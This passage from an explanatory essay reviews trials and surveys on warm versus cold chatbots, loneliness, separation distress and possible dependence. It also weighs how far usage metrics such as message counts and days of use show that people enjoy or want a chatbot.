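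To check the self-reports against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. In the month-long group, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported much more separation distress than the others (66 points against 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high in this group as in the group that had one conversation, which implies that about 28% of the one-conversation group said goodbye.

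Even these goodbyes, the trial's only behavioural measure of wanting, are hard to interpret. Some must have been politeness. On average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because the coldest version received unexpectedly many goodbyes. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

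A month with a warm chatbot also raised people's stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future by 5.8 points compared with a cold one. Discussing emotional subjects raised it by 7.5 points compared with discussing policy. Neither effect was significant among people who had only one conversation. A chatbot may help create the preference its users later judge it by, as the feed did when it turned Bob towards conspiracy theories. But someone who had never considered talking to a chatbot about their divorce may also have learned that it helps.

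### People who liked the chatbot less and missed it more

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting moved in opposite directions, so Kirk and colleagues fitted a line to each person's ratings and sorted participants by whether the lines rose or fell.

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
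| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

For the largest group, liking and wanting grew together. If these people had been free to use the chatbot as they pleased, their return visits would probably have been a fair sign of enjoyment. In another group, liking fell while distress rose, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a possible sign of dependency. That group is large enough to worry anyone who relies on return visits as a measure of enjoyment.

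The 23.0% does not estimate how many people became dependent, because the sorting used only the direction of each line. A person whose liking fell by one point counts the same as one who came to hate the chatbot, and the man whose sadness rose only in the last week would count as wanting the chatbot more.

For every 23 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed falling liking and rising distress. The difference is about 4 percentage points, and the published odds ratio of 1.28 implies rates of roughly 25% with a warm chatbot and 21% with a cold one. Most people who showed this pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore have shown it with a cold one too, so a bond with a warm companion is unlikely to explain the pattern in general. The difference was larger, at one extra case for every 11 people, when people who discussed emotional subjects with a warm chatbot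 were compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one.

### Better moods without better health

People felt slightly more positive right after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. By the end, the two groups scored the same on emotional health, an index based mainly on wellbeing, anxiety and depression. The difference was 0.00 SD (95% CI −0.05 to 0.05), so a large effect in either direction is unlikely. Warmth also had no significant effect on social health, which covered loneliness and contact with friends and family.

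Discussing emotional subjects for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing policy, by 0.06 SD. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who debated policy scored 0.09 SD higher and those who discussed their feelings scored about the same. This suggests that debating policy helped, rather than that discussing feelings did harm. But the researchers recruited the one-conversation group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. People who sign up for a month of daily conversations may differ from people who sign up for one, so the apparent benefit of debating policy could reflect who took part.

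Other trials have compared chatbots with other activities. In a randomised study of 296 new university students, some texted a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks, some texted another student they didn't know, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted another student became less lonely. The chatbot improved mood more than the diary did, but was no better at reducing loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which daily conversations with an AI companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships compared with playing word games.

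Even chatbots that aren't companions may affect people's social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most participants used the assistants mainly for productivity. The longer break made people less lonely and led them to see more people in person, and they were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to a chatbot.

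Productivity users may never feel attached to ChatGPT, and they can be right that each answer saved them time. If the result holds up, the loss comes from missed conversations, such as one with a colleague who would have explained a spreadsheet formula and then suggested lunch. Neither a thumbs-up rating nor a measure of separation distress would detect that loss. However, participants knew whether they were giving up AI for two weeks, so some may have made a special effort to see people.

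### Does more use go with feeling better or worse?

Researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's manner more easily than how long people use it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. It randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen subjects.

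Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and hardly changed over the four weeks. The researchers had asked participants to use the chatbot, so this steady use doesn't necessarily reflect lasting appeal. Some participants averaged as much as 28 minutes a day. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and reported more emotional dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

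The extra minutes may not have caused any of this, because people chose how long to talk. If a woman's partner leaves her in the second week, she may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT for longer. People assigned to the expressive voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people assigned to type, yet they reported less dependence for a given amount of use. A feature can therefore increase use without increasing dependence. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

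Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters and other invented personalities. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at the follow-up was associated with less time spent with other people and lower wellbeing.

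The associations were very small. Initial use that was one standard deviation more intense was associated, through continued heavy use, with wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, roughly the difference between the 50th and 49th percentiles. Initial use had no significant direct association with later wellbeing. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing and current chatbot use, so they can't tell which changed first. For example, someone who moves to a new city may see fewer friends, feel worse and then turn to Character.AI for company.

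Results were the opposite for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,284 new users, who chose how much to use it. Over four weeks, their average life satisfaction rose from 5.0 to 5.5 out of 10, and their sleep and relationships improved by similar amounts. People who used Ash on more days improved slightly more. Ten extra days of use was associated with a life satisfaction score about 0.27 points higher, after adjusting for starting scores. The number of messages people sent was not significantly associated with any of these outcomes.

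This is weak evidence for favoring return visits over message counts. The study had no control group, and people often start using a mental-health app when they feel unusually bad, so many would have improved anyway. It also included only people who completed a questionnaire in the app after four weeks. If Ash helped some users and disappointed others, the disappointed ones would have been more likely to leave, so the remaining users would look better than the people who signed up. All four researchers report payment or funding from the company behind Ash.

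Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest that encouraging people to return regularly may do more good than encouraging long conversations, but their data can't establish this. People may open the app more because it is already helping them, and a reminder that brings back someone it isn't helping would add an active day without the benefit. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to send reminders to a random half of users and compare how both halves fared, including people who stopped using the app.

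### When people use a chatbot less

In the nutrition trial by Li and colleagues, people used the chatbot much less by the end, even though the researchers paid them, sent reminders and asked them to use it at least five times a week. The 81 people who finished each used one of three versions. One sent fixed messages, another reworded them, and the third also offered advice on difficulties such as eating under stress.

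| Version | Weekly messages, week 1 | Weekly messages, week 7 | Days of use, week 1 | Days of use, week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages | 23.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Reworded messages | 24.3 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Reworded messages and advice | 27.8 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The number of messages fell by more than half in every group, but the number of days people used the chatbot fell much less, and rose slightly among people with the fullest version. A company would therefore conclude either that people were abandoning the chatbot or that they were using it fairly steadily, depending on whether it counted messages or days. The steady use is weak evidence that people wanted the chatbot, because they knew they were supposed to keep using it, and the fullest version also offered advice every Friday.

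Messages may have fallen for reasons other than boredom. In the first week, people may have sent extra messages to find out what the chatbot could do, and by the seventh they may have known which request gave them the summary they wanted. If so, fewer messages would mean better service. Some people were frustrated, since between a third and three-fifths of each group reported that the chatbot had trouble understanding them. None of the versions consistently improved diet or mood, so people may also have stopped expecting much from the chatbot.

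Among the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues reached a year later, about three-quarters were still using it. The study only included people who had already used Character.AI for over a month, which excluded anyone who had tired of it in the first few weeks, so the figure doesn't show that companions hold people's interest better than diet advice. The most intensive users were more likely to continue, but those who used it mainly for companionship were not.

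### Telling novelty, satiation and dependence apart

Enjoyment of a chatbot can fall over several weeks for at least two ordinary reasons. Its jokes may have been fun only because they were new, or people may have tired of it through repeated use, as they do with songs and videos. Someone who is tired of a chatbot can still be dependent on it, because dependence concerns whether they can comfortably stop using it.

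| Observation | Novelty wearing off | Satiation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment after a two-week break | Stays low | Recovers | Could do either |
| Feelings during the break | Little distress | Little distress | Distress or craving |
| Use when nobody pays or reminds people | Falls and stays low | Falls, then recovers after a rest | Continues even if people want to cut down |

The overall trends in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing ratings before and after weekends, when participants had no conversations, could help. If satiation built up over five days and faded over two, ratings should drop from Monday to Friday and partly recover the following Monday. If novelty was wearing off, they should keep falling from one Monday to the next. A weekend may be too short for much recovery, so a better test would give a randomly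 chosen group a two-week break in the middle of a longer trial.

Such a trial should also vary when people expect to lose the chatbot. In week three, researchers could tell a random half of participants that they would keep access for another two months. If sadness still rose in that group in week four, the approaching end of the study could not be the reason.

The best test of wanting is what people do once the study stops paying them. After the two weeks of texting, students who had been paired with another student were the most likely to carry on, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the diary. Texting another student was also the only one of the three activities that reduced loneliness. More people continued with the chatbot than with the diary, although neither had reduced loneliness. They may have continued because the chatbot improved their moods, which is a good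 reason. In the 21-day trial, researchers checked four weeks later and found that word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion.

There is some evidence that users are distressed when an update changes how their chatbot behaves. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study of 54,861 Reddit posts by users of ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app, before and after such updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced the less effusive GPT-5. Some people wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. But people who post about a chatbot are likely to be unusually devoted to it, and some of the negative posts may be the usual complaints of customers who lose a feature they value and have paid for. Grief over losing a chatbot also doesn't show that a person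 would have been better off without it.

Researchers have not yet shown that chatbots commonly cause clinical dependence. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*, reports that a review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds but no convincing evidence of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that a larger dose typically strengthens dependence in ordinary addictions, whereas in their study the warmest chatbot produced less attachment than a moderately warm one.

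Even clear evidence of wanting without liking would not show whether people endorse their use. A widower might enjoy his evening conversations with a chatbot less than he did at first, miss them badly when the service is down, and still be glad to have them. Drawing on the experiments on phone apps, researchers could test for endorsement by letting people limit the next day's conversations or choose a colder version for the coming month, then checking whether those who like the chatbot less but miss it more are the ones who do so.
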